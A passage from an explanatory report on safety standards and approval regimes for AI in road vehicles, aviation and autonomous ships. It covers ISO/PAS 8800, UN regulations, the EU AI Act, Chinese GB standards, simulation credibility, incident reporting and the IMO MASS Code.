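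| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements on the same subject | Comments on the draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
| Six Chinese GB/Z drafts | AI in vehicles | Open for comment until 10 December 2026 |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers series-production road vehicles except mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready. According to Hawkins, developers must define the range of inputs, trace each AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement or a possible cause of error, and analyse the datasets for gaps. They must also report any part of the input range where the system falls short, so that the vehicle's designers can deal with it.

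ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify an acceptable miss rate. ISO's August 2024 draft explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed product requirements. Each project therefore has to build its own safety case.

The successor will have several parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts will cover machine learning. Under ISO's 36-month limit, approval could come as late as autumn 2029. Work on two supporting reports began in June 2026. The German standards body, DIN, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

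Makers of delivery robots and other machines outside the car industry can use ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It describes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a design tool. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, TS 22440 will add requirements to be used together with existing functional-safety standards. The draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and closed for comment in April.

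The six Chinese drafts of 10 November 2026 cover information security, data security, risk assessment and governance, the development of end-to-end models, the testing of systems built on them, and technical requirements and tests for AI driving systems in general. The two on end-to-end models fill a gap. An end-to-end network may never produce a list of pedestrians, and without one testers cannot apply a miss-rate limit. They would have to judge the driving itself or require the developer to add an output that shows what the network has detected.

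According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, four Chinese agencies are already checking whether vehicles and their cloud platforms have adequate AI protections, as part of a one-year enforcement campaign that began in August 2026. The guidance could give inspectors and companies a common reference.

The main requirements in the UN driving texts apply to the automated driving system as a whole, whether its software is learned or hand-written. The draft GTR included a statement on the use of AI, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a paper that clarified that statement.

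### Machine learning in aviation

Aviation authorities set numerical safety objectives for aircraft functions, such as a maximum probability of failure per flight hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) found that several aviation guidelines give no examples of turning these objectives into performance limits for a single component and do not apply to components that contain machine learning.

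The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It builds on "learning assurance", a concept from EASA's earlier work. Under learning assurance, an applicant defines the conditions a model must handle, controls the data and shows that the model works on new data. The guidance did not cover the most autonomous systems, which matter most for uncrewed aircraft. In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications.

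SAE's G-34 committee and WG-114, a working group of the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, are working on a joint process standard (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). They have focused on models that stop learning before entering service. This makes updates easier to control because the aircraft flies with the same model that the developer tested.

### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles, aircraft and ships

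The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* counts automated driving among the high-risk uses. But most of these requirements do not apply directly to cars, drones and marine equipment. The Act lists the EU laws on these products separately and amends them to make the European Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components.

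The Act will therefore affect carmakers mainly through type approval. When the Commission revises its rules for fully automated vehicles, it may have to consider whether to ask for evidence about training data. Because it only has to "take into account" the Act's requirements, it can adapt them, as it will need to do for human oversight of a vehicle with no driver. At sea, the Act takes effect through the law on marine equipment, which covers devices on board but not the ship as a whole.

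### AI-specific clauses or technology-neutral outcomes

Supporters of AI-specific clauses argue that the older standards leave too much out. The proposal for TS 22440, published by BSI, says that these gaps make it difficult for industries to adopt AI. Dataset clauses also let an assessor find a weakness before anyone is hurt. If a dataset contains no wheelchair users, the assessor has good reason to doubt a detector trained on it, however well it has done on the test track.

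The case for technology-neutral rules is that failing to detect a pedestrian causes the same harm whether the software is a neural network or a hand-written program. Rules about particular techniques also become outdated quickly, and a company could argue that its software does not count as AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) found that its statistical methods worked largely independently of the technology, though machine learning needed extra care with overfitting, where a model does well on familiar data and badly on new data. The paper also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into limits for its components, which it argues nobody has done for Level 3 systems.

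The disagreement depends largely on how much outcome testing can prove before sale. If a manufacturer could test a shuttle with 30,000 varied pedestrians in every relevant condition, regulators would have little need to ask about training data. Manufacturers usually cannot test that much, so the data and the training process provide evidence that driving tests leave out. This evidence is indirect, because a network trained on an excellent dataset can still perform badly.

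Drafters can combine the two approaches by setting the same outcome limits for every system and requiring extra evidence for any component whose behaviour comes from data. This wording avoids arguments over the definition of AI and also covers a conventional program whose settings engineers have tuned on recorded drives. China's split between the binding GB 44721-2026 and the advisory GB/Z drafts is similar, but regulators can be sure of seeing the evidence about data only if the mandatory standard requires it.

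## Writing the tests and deciding who judges the result

Each requirement in a standard needs a method for checking it and somebody to judge the result. Drafters can easily omit one. In September 2026, three months after the UN vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185, Britain listed requirements in the regulation that have no assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When a requirement has no assessment provision, the assessor has to invent a check or skip the requirement. Drafters can avoid these gaps with a table that gives the method, the evidence and the judge for every requirement. If they cannot fill in a row, the requirement is probably too vague to check.

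### What each method can and cannot show

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Whether the company looked for hazards and acted on what it found | How the vehicle actually drives |
| Simulation | How the result changes over thousands of speeds, distances and layouts, including dangerous ones | Effects that the model leaves out |
| Test track | What the real sensors and brakes do in a chosen situation | Situations that nobody chose or that the equipment cannot stage |
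| Public road | How the vehicle copes with ordinary traffic and local road markings | Rare dangers |
| Monitoring in service | Problems across the whole fleet, including after updates | Anything before people are exposed to the risk |

The choice between road, track and simulated tests depends mainly on how often a situation arises and how dangerous it is to stage. Road tests suit merging and giving way, which come up every hour. They are poor for checking rare events, because a situation that arises once in 1,000 hours has only a 1.5% chance of appearing in a 15-hour test. If the situation is dangerous but simple, a track test with a dummy is better. If it has many variations, a laboratory can simulate most of them and repeat a few on the track.

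For the campus shuttle, the division might look like this:

| Requirement | Method | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for people who step out from behind parked vehicles | Simulation of many layouts, with a sample repeated on the track | Independent laboratory |
| Stops safely if the front scanner fails | Track test with the power cut | Independent laboratory |
| Gives way at crossings | Drive on the campus route | Assessor on board |
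| Engineers investigate every near miss | Audit of records | Auditor |
| Injures no more people than a human-driven minibus on similar routes | Monitoring in service | Authority, using the manufacturer's data |

### How a simulation earns credibility

A simulated shuttle can pass tests that the real vehicle would fail if, for example, the model has better brakes, so regulators assess the simulation itself as well as its results. The UN texts require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). The European Commission's 2022 rules cover five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The Commission's research centre, the JRC, has written technical guidance on this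 assessment, and UNECE's UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex on the subject.

A developer can build the evidence in six steps:

1. **State the purpose.** For example, the simulation predicts whether the shuttle stops for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.
2. **Check the software.** Engineers look for errors in the code and the calculations.
3. **Compare it with physical runs.** These must not be the runs that the engineers used to tune the model, since agreement with those proves little.
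4. **State the uncertainty.** The developer reports how far the real vehicle may differ from the prediction.
5. **Set limits of use.** If the physical runs took place on dry asphalt at up to 25 km/h, the simulation says nothing reliable about ice.
6. **Repeat the comparison** whenever the vehicle or the simulator changes.

Leggett and Calcroft's *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework*, from a British project, compared simulated and physical tests of a 2021 Toyota C-HR at 60 km/h. The project used the Toyota's driver assistance as a stand-in for automated lane-keeping because no car with automated lane-keeping was on public sale in Britain. The tests covered cut-ins, and cut-outs in which the obstacle was a stationary car.

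| Test | In simulation | On the track |
|---|---|---|
| 11 harder cut-ins ("+1.0 s") | The car generally avoided a collision with gentle braking | The car braked unreliably, and the test driver often had to intervene |
| 11 easier cut-ins ("+2.0 s") | The car avoided a collision | The car mostly avoided a collision |
| Cut-outs | The car avoided a collision, with peak braking of about 11 m/s² | The car avoided a collision, with lower peak braking |

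The serious mismatch is in the harder cut-ins, because an authority that relied on the simulation would have passed a car that needed rescuing on the track. The simulated radar had an ideal view of the other car, but the track test may have been unrealistic too. Its soft dummy car was certified as a realistic radar target only from the front and rear, and a car that cuts in mostly shows its side. A real car might have been easier to detect, so a drafter should specify the quality of both the dummy and the simulation.

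In the cut-outs, both methods gave the same verdict, but the braking differed. The simulated car briefly lost track of the stationary car and then braked very hard. At a constant 11 m/s², a car stops from 60 km/h in 12.6 m. At 7.6 m/s², the full braking assumed in one of the driver models in Regulation No. 157, it needs 18.3 m. A simulation with overly strong brakes could therefore show the car stopping before an obstacle that a real car would hit. Drafters should require developers to compare the braking over time as well as whether the car crashed.

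The project tested one car, and its simulation combined models of separate components because the team had no complete model from Toyota. Leggett and Calcroft concluded that manufacturers should run most simulations, using their own better models, while independent testers check a sample on the track. That gives the manufacturer control over most of the evidence, so the sample has to be large enough to reveal when a model overstates the car's performance.

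Stated uncertainty can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose a simulation predicts that the campus shuttle will stop 0.8 m short of a pedestrian. In ten matching track runs, the real shuttle stops on average 0.3 m closer than predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The corrected prediction is 0.5 m. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of real runs would end in time, the developer must subtract a further 2.91 standard deviations, or 0.58 m, if the errors follow a normal distribution. The shuttle fails by 8 cm. With 30 runs and the same average and spread, the multiplier falls to 2.22, and the shuttle passes with 6 cm to spare. (These figures are invented, but the multipliers are standard statistical values.)

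Repeating the simulation would not reveal this spread, because in the British project identical settings always gave identical results. Each test point therefore needed only one simulated run. Measuring the spread requires physical runs or deliberately varying inputs such as grip and the other car's radar reflection.

The UN forum is also considering whether to allow simulation as an optional substitute for physical tests in its other vehicle rules. Britain and the European Commission based their proposal for this on Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop left several points open, including how to define levels of credibility, what safety margin should cover the uncertainty and what qualifications an assessor needs.

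### China's three layers and their test standards

GB 44721-2026 combines an examination of the company, an audit of its documents and tests of the vehicle. SESEC describes all three as compulsory.

| Layer | What the examiners check | A question they could ask about a shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Company's safety capability | Management of safety from development to updates, accidents and suppliers | How does the company find out that a supplier has changed the camera? |
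| Safety file | Functions, design, operating principles, risks and countermeasures | Do the listed risks include people hidden by hedges? |
| Third-party confirmation tests | The vehicle's behaviour | Does the shuttle do what the file claims? |

The manufacturer submits the safety file before it launches a model. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a 17-page appendix specifies what the file must contain. Regulators can review the manufacturer's safety management periodically, so the first layer continues after approval.

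Each kind of confirmation test has its own companion standard: GB/T 47025 for simulation, GB/T 41798 for the track and GB/T 44719 for public roads. Shared methods make it easier to compare results from different laboratories. They also let manufacturers know in advance what to prepare for, so the audit of the safety file has to cover situations the standard tests omit.

The draft Road Traffic Safety Law would also require a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS) to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules at a qualified institution before its maker could produce or import it. A draft mandatory standard with methods for such a test went out for comment in September 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The same guide describes the enforcement campaign that four agencies began in August, which covers whether companies have adequately validated their automated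 functions and kept complete logs.

### Recording and reporting under the UN texts

After the tests are over, a vehicle's records show how it drives. Both UN texts require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). A DSSAD logs the operation of the driving system, whereas the event data recorder in many ordinary cars stores data about a crash. In May 2026 the drafting group proposed that recorded images run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 97 m in the seven seconds before the event.

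Records of what a vehicle did may not explain why it did it. Japan raised this problem with end-to-end systems in October 2026 and asked the UN group to consider specific requirements for such systems. China already requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) under GB 44497-2024, and its Supreme People's Court has said that courts may order companies to hand over complete records when these are needed to establish the cause of a crash.

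The European Commission's rules distinguish monitoring, in which the manufacturer collects evidence about its vehicles on the road, from reporting, in which it passes evidence to the authority. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise the UN deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Critical event | Promptly |
| Follow-up, where required | Within 30 days |
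| Safety performance data | Every year |

Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, driving outside the operational design domain (ODD), cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. A requirement to report them "promptly" is hard to enforce without a number of hours or days. Shanghai's test rules set a precise limit for another duty, giving an operator 15 minutes to send staff to a stuck driverless vehicle.

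The definition of a reportable event matters as much as the reporting deadline. A manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a minimal risk condition when it needs to. In April 2026 SAE pointed out that this does not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In July the drafting group removed the choice of stopping place from its proposed guidance and postponed the question of stops that might contribute to a collision. A shuttle that stopped on a tram line might therefore go unreported unless there was a collision.

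SAE also proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would spare authorities many trivial reports, but the manufacturer would normally do the analysis. A drafter could also require companies to report the raw number of such problems, so that the authority can question their conclusions.

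Authorities would prefer to spot danger before a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission showed the UN group how well two indicators separate crashes from normal driving, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator shows more danger for a randomly chosen crash than for a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But normal driving is far more common than crashes, so most alarms from such an indicator would still be false. The indicators are better suited to comparing fleets or software versions than to judging single events.

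Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises this reliance on evidence from the road, arguing that the EU's 2022 rules never resolve the uncertainty before approval and make the public the subjects of a continuing experiment. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association, by contrast, expects China's mandatory standard to help stop carmakers from treating customers as test subjects. Eriksson is right that approval leaves a lot unknown, since no test before sale can measure a very low death rate, but rules can limit the size of the experiment. An authority could approve 20 shuttles first and allow 200 only after a stated number of hours without a serious event, although this would delay the income that pays for the vehicles.

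### Type approval and self-certification

| | Type approval | Self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | The authority or a technical service, meaning a testing body that works for it | The manufacturer |
| When the authority examines the evidence | Before sale | Usually after sale, through spot checks or investigations |
| Requirements that suit it | Can include expert judgement | Need a test that anyone can repeat |
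| Main cost | Expert staff and delay | Faults may hurt people before the authority finds them |

The same requirement may need different wording under type approval and self-certification. Under type approval, a standard can tell the assessor to choose places on the campus route where a pedestrian could be hidden. Under self-certification, the manufacturer needs to know what it is promising, so the standard could require the shuttle to stop for a dummy at any speed up to 15 km/h, with the van that hides the dummy anywhere within a stated range of positions. The authority can later buy a shuttle and test any point in that range. The requirement is then objective and the exact test stays undisclosed, but the manufacturer has to gather evidence for the whole range.

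Self-certification also depends more on reporting. If the authority does not see the safety case before sale, crash reports and customer complaints may be its first sign of a problem. A country that chooses self-certification to save on assessors will need investigators, access to vehicle data and the power to order recalls.

### How assessments fail and what the remedies cost

The usual remedy for tuning a system to known tests is to vary the tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an explanation for Regulation No. 185 under which the assessor derives test situations from the driving feature, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. Random checks help only if there are enough of them. If a shuttle fails in 5% of the situations in its safety case, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one failure, and 59 are needed to reach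 95%. The laboratory has to pay for the extra runs or simulate them, and vehicles given different tests are harder to compare. Adding a short fixed list of tests to the random checks would keep some results comparable.

In Leggett and Calcroft's project, early runs by Thatcham Research, the project leader, suggested that the Toyota could not cope with the hardest cut-out, but two other test sites, HORIBA MIRA and UTAC, found that it could. Thatcham had used a Ford Fiesta as the lead car, the one that changes lane, while the others used a Volvo XC90 and a Mercedes A-Class, which steered more responsively. A standard can reduce such differences by specifying the lead car and the number of runs, though this requires more equipment and track time.

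Human assessors also disagree about what good driving is. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a study design in which expert assessors record their opinions of a person's driving. If several assessors rated the same shuttle journey, an authority could measure how much their ratings differ before relying on a single assessor.

Authorities can also compare their assessment methods. Before an authority grants a manufacturer's first approval under the UN cybersecurity regulation, it must share information with the other authorities, which have 14 days to comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A similar procedure for driving systems would delay approval by at least two weeks and require the authority to reveal how it assesses them. For now, the UN is holding workshops until November 2028 to help countries apply the two driving texts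 in the same way.

Few authorities have people who can judge a radar model, a neural network and a safety case. One remedy is to assess the automated driving system (ADS) once, as a separate unit that several vehicle makers can install. Britain set out the difficulties with this in October 2026. The requirements are hard to split, a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker, and it may be unclear who is legally responsible. The same ADS may also drive differently in a heavier vehicle, so each vehicle model would still need some tests.

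Another proposal would have a single authority approve both the vehicle and the manufacturer's management systems, so that one authority would see all the evidence together. According to GlobalAutoRegs, carmakers and suppliers object that a company would need two or three approvals of the same management system, presumably because companies use different authorities for different models.

**Software updates.** An approval covers only the software that the assessors examined. If an assessment takes three months and the developer releases a new version every month, the approved version is three releases old by the time the assessment ends. Sandhu and colleagues note that the UN texts exclude by assumption the most extreme case, a vehicle that learns on the road and changes its own driving in real time. The problem remains for ordinary updates, including retrained networks.

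Under the European Commission's rules, the manufacturer defines an identification number for the software that matters to the approval, and an inspector can use it to check whether a vehicle is running approved software. The weak point is that the manufacturer also decides whether a change is important enough to take to the authority. China's mandatory standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, requires an audited update process and tests on the vehicle, including for over-the-air updates.

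In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, covering data, model development and changes, partly so that authorities would not have to repeat the approval for each new model. This would be cheaper and would let companies fix faults quickly. However, the authority would trust the process without seeing how the new version drives.

One compromise is to make the amount of retesting depend on how much the driving changes. The developer runs the old and new versions through the same library of simulated situations and compares the results for each situation. Suppose the old version fails in 40 of 10,000 situations and the new one in 30. If the old version handled 20 of those 30, the update has introduced new dangers despite reducing the total number of failures, and the laboratory should repeat those 20 situations on the track before release. This method requires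 a credible simulation and a library that the developer has not used for training. It also requires a threshold above which the authority must approve the update. The UN group has put update thresholds on its list for the next round of amendments.

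## Adapting rules that assume a human driver or crew

An automated vehicle or ship must meet the ordinary rules for its type, however well its automated system performs in its own tests. Most of these rules assume that somebody is on board. Rule-makers can go through the existing texts, find each clause that assumes a driver or crew, and decide whether to keep, reword, waive or replace it. They can instead write new limits for a new kind of machine, as authorities often do for small drones and pavement robots.

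### A test for each clause

The reviewer needs to know what safety purpose each clause served, and who or what serves that purpose now.

| Existing clause | Purpose | What serves it now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes stop the vehicle within a set distance | Avoiding collisions | The same brakes | Keep |
| A lamp warns the driver of low brake pressure | Somebody stops before the brakes fail | The automated driving system (ADS) | Reword: the warning must reach whatever is driving |
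| The driver can read the speedometer | The driver obeys the speed limit | The ADS, which receives the speed directly | Waive, if nobody can drive the vehicle by hand |
| A crew member patrols the ship for fire | Somebody finds a fire early | Nothing, until the designer adds sensors | Replace with a requirement for remote detection |

Waiving a rule is the riskiest decision. It is safe only if the rule's purpose no longer applies or another binding rule now covers it. If another rule covers it, the reviewer should record which one.

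Some clauses have two purposes. A windscreen rule gives the driver a clear view and protects passengers from broken glass, so a reviewer adapting it for a driverless shuttle can waive the visibility requirement but should keep the glass-safety requirement.

A search for the words "driver" and "crew" also misses the things people do that no rule requires, such as noticing a burning smell or an odd vibration. Hullproof, a maritime vendor, points out that a ship without a crew loses the human monitoring of its condition that shipping has always relied on. Reviewers can find such tasks by watching people at work on a similar vehicle or ship and checking whether any clause covers what they do.

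### The UN review of vehicle regulations

In March 2026, three months before the UN vehicle forum amended about 90 regulations, its expert groups had 93 proposals ready or under review, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Each of the forum's working parties handled its own regulations. In April, the working party on general safety adopted 23 proposals and sent them to the June vote, according to the session report in UNECE's *UN R159* (2026). The proposals covered subjects including speedometers, glazing, mirrors, controls, alarms and gas-powered vehicles.

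UN Regulation No. 159 covers systems that warn the driver of a lorry or bus about a pedestrian or cyclist close in front as the vehicle moves off. The proposed amendment puts automated vehicles into two categories, X and Y, and exempts category Y entirely. For category X, the treatment depends on whether a person on board can drive:

| Category X vehicle | Treatment |
|---|---|
| No manual mode for use on board | Exempt |
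| Manual mode that does not use a driver's seat | May meet alternative requirements |
| Manual mode with a driver's seat | Needs the warning system, with conditions for switching it off and on automatically when an ADS is in use |

The last row matters because the warning is essential once a person takes over, even though it is useless while the ADS drives. If the warning system failed to switch back on, the driver would get no warning and might not realize it.

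Regulation No. 167 sets how well a driver must be able to see pedestrians and cyclists directly through the windows. *UN R167* (2026), a January draft from the international carmakers' association, OICA, has the same exemptions. It requires other vehicles with an ADS to comply when a person drives them. A lorry with both modes therefore needs the larger windows all the time, because windows, unlike a warning system, cannot be switched on at the handover. The working party replaced this draft with a later version in April.

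Rules on the driver's view also need a point to measure from. Engineers locate the driver's eyes from the seat, using a standard mannequin. Without a driver's seat, a laboratory has no such point and could not run the test even if the clause still applied. A vehicle that a technician moves with a handheld controller therefore needs a different requirement, based on where the technician stands.

When a vehicle is exempt from the moving-off rule, the general duty in Regulation No. 185 to detect and respond to other road users replaces the rule's fixed test as the way to achieve its purpose. A shuttle with its sensors on the roof could have a blind area just in front of the bumper, where a child might bend down to pick up a ball. Drafters who waive a fixed test for the driver could keep it as a confirmatory test for the ADS.

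With so many amendments, wording can also become inconsistent between regulations. France's representative told the forum in March that minor editorial discrepancies might remain between the working parties' documents, and the forum agreed to accept corrections. The expert groups were generally due to disband after June, although France left open the possibility of more work. Somebody will still have to check that future amendments do not again assume a driver.

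### From the 2018 scoping exercise to a maritime code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) started with a similar review. In 2018 its safety, legal and facilitation committees each began a scoping exercise, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Reviewers sorted treaty provisions by whether they ruled out autonomous ships, needed clarifying or posed no obstacle. They then considered whether an interpretation, an amendment or a new instrument would solve each problem. The safety committee finished its exercise in 2021. The same questions came up in treaty after treaty, such as who counts as the "master" or "crew" of a ship controlled from shore. This repetition favoured a single new code over many separate amendments.

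*Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported that the IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in the second half of 2024 and bring a mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028. The IMO adopted the voluntary code in May 2026 and now aims for a mandatory one in 2032.

The UN vehicle forum amended each regulation once for everyone. The IMO left the existing treaties in place and supplemented them with its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), so each applicant has to review the clauses that affect its own ship. The applicant submits a "regulatory gap analysis" that lists every affected rule and the proposed alternative. The flag state (the country where the ship is registered) decides whether to accept it.

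### What the code covers

The code applies to cargo ships covered by the SOLAS treaty when the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for the ships' autonomous or remote functions. It excludes high-speed craft and warships. The IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships below 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

The code applies to each of a ship's functions separately. If a crew steers a ship but operators ashore run its engines, the code can apply to the engines alone. Adding automation brings a ship under the code only if the technology supplements or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do.

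The technical chapters are goal-based. Each starts with a goal, divides it into functional requirements and, for many of these, lists "expected performances" that would satisfy them. The chapter on fire shows how the code replaces a person:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Fire-safety systems and equipment are effective |
| Functional requirement | The ship has means to detect, confirm and locate a fire |
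| Expected performances | Detection and confirmation are independent of each other, and an alarm that nobody acknowledges sets off a second one |

On a conventional ship, a crew member can confirm an alarm by going to look. A crewless ship might use a heat sensor to raise the alarm and a camera to confirm it. The code requires "timely" detection but sets no time limit, so two flag states could accept quite different systems.

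Even when a ship has no crew, its master must still help people in distress at sea, because that duty protects people outside the ship. The code also requires that people be able to use the rescue equipment without a crew's help, and that survivors on board have somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the operators ashore.

A car can often reach a minimal risk condition by stopping at the roadside, but a ship that stops its engines may drift onto rocks. The code requires a predefined "fallback state", such as anchoring or holding position, for when the ship leaves its "operational envelope". This envelope is the limits within which the whole ship can operate safely, while an "operational design domain" is the limits of an individual system. If fog takes a camera outside its domain but radar is enough to navigate safely, the ship is in a "degraded state" and can continue. Road standards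 use these terms differently, so clauses borrowed from them need checking.

### The master and the remote operations centre

Every ship under the code has a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene, whatever the mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore. A ship can have several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time.

The code does not expressly stop one person from being master of several ships. But if one ship has an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, must be able to control it until the emergency is over. Someone else would then need to take charge of the other ships, and the code requires enough time and information for that handover. A flag state could avoid the problem by limiting the number of ships per master or requiring a reserve master.

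Under one clause, the master should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would require the master to travel to a crewless ship whenever a technician visits. It would also be impossible to follow when such a ship picks up survivors in mid-ocean, although the rescue chapter clearly provides for survivors to communicate with a centre ashore. Wording such as "persons carried as part of the planned voyage" would avoid both problems.

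The centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) explains that the ship's flag state is responsible for that certificate. DNV is a classification society, a private body that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them. A centre that operates six ships under three flags would need six certificates, and all three flag states would have to approve its plan for sharing watches. Only one location may control a ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre must show which location is in control.

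The code extends some rules by interpretation. The international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping assumes that the people on watch are on the ship. The code lets a flag state treat the centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, so that the watchkeeping rules can also apply ashore. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), one delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this. The objection is reasonable, because an operator ashore cannot feel the ship roll and depends on a data link. The code's requirement for extra training in remote operation partly addresses this concern.

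Working from a late draft of the code, Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. The two are logically compatible, since a system can choose its own course while a person supervises it. But the final code also requires operators always to be "able and prepared to take over", so a crewless ship still needs people on duty ashore. Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, another classification society, describes in *MASS Momentum* how the industry has also moved from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

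### Equivalence with a conventional ship

The basic requirement for approval is that the ship be as safe as people would expect a conventional ship to be. The applicant and the flag state agree on detailed criteria, and the approval process then runs from preliminary design through testing to operation. Simulation can support full-scale tests but not replace them.

Take the collision regulations, which require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". An applicant with a crewless coastal freighter could work through the clause like this:

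1. **Purpose.** Somebody notices another vessel, a light or a fog signal early enough to avoid a collision.
2. **What serves it now.** Cameras, microphones and radar gather the information, and a remote operator supervises.
3. **Decision.** The duty stays, because the code requires compliance with the collision regulations, and the gap analysis records the new way of meeting it.
4. **Evidence.** The applicant compares the equipment with trained lookouts in the same darkness, fog and rain, using small wooden boats as well as large ships.

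The result depends on which conventional ship the flag state uses for comparison. A camera system might do better than a tired lookout at night but worse than an alert one at spotting a kayak. Somebody has to define the comparison, as with the "competent and careful driver" in the road rules.

An overall comparison could hide a shift in risk, as with death rates on the road. A crewless ship has no crew to injure, so its total expected casualties could fall even if it hit more fishing boats. The code's opening clause on risk assessment mentions people on board, the environment and the ship itself, but not people on other vessels. Friedman likewise found that the draft dealt more with risks to autonomous systems than with risks they might cause. Later clauses do protect other ships, for example when the system acts to avoid a collision, but a flag state should still ask for a separate comparison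 of the risk to other vessels.

Under the code's software principles, software should be explainable for all its decision-making processes, which developers cannot fully achieve with large neural networks. A flag state that read this strictly could exclude many modern perception systems, while a more lenient one might accept a general description of how the developer trained them.

### National approvals and class rules

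Before the code, companies relied on experimental approvals and arrangements with individual flag states, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. Norway issued guidance in 2020 that used the IMO's existing procedure for approving alternative designs. Approval under the new code follows the same procedure, so much of the evidence from earlier projects should still be useful. Britain added rules for small remotely operated vessels to its workboat code in 2023. National rules like these will remain important because many uncrewed survey and patrol boats are well below 500 gross tonnage.

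Classification societies developed their own systems. DNV's has four modes (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy), according to Hullproof. Flag states and societies now have several differences to reconcile with the code:

- **Labels.** One mode may not describe the whole ship, because the code's certificate records who or what performs each function in each phase of the voyage.
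- **Responsibility.** A ship classed as fully autonomous still needs a master who can intervene.
- **Shore staff.** A centre that operated under an earlier approval now needs its own certificate and a document setting its minimum staffing.
- **Change of flag.** The certificate lapses when a ship moves to another country's register, and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies.

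Flag states may let classification societies issue the certificates, so the societies' internal rules could in practice determine what counts as "timely" fire detection, at least on the ships those societies inspect.

A certificate does not guarantee entry to foreign waters either. The IMO urges governments to make it easier for ships that comply with the code to operate, but governments may add safety measures within their own jurisdictions. At the May meeting, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships. Ports are also gaining their own experience. CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) reports that Singapore's port authority announced trials with the company Ocean Infinity in August 2026.

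### A voluntary trial phase or a binding rule

The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. The IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to gather evidence for the mandatory version. The dates below come from IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The safety committee works on a framework for the trial phase |
| 2028 | The IMO develops the mandatory code and considers a new SOLAS chapter |
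| By 1 July 2030 | The IMO adopts the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

A trial phase lets the IMO find clauses that do not work, such as the one on persons on board, before they become binding. Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code* compares the phase to a stress test and warns against treating it as a passive reporting exercise. The trial also gives flag states time to train assessors. At the May session, delegations noted that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships.

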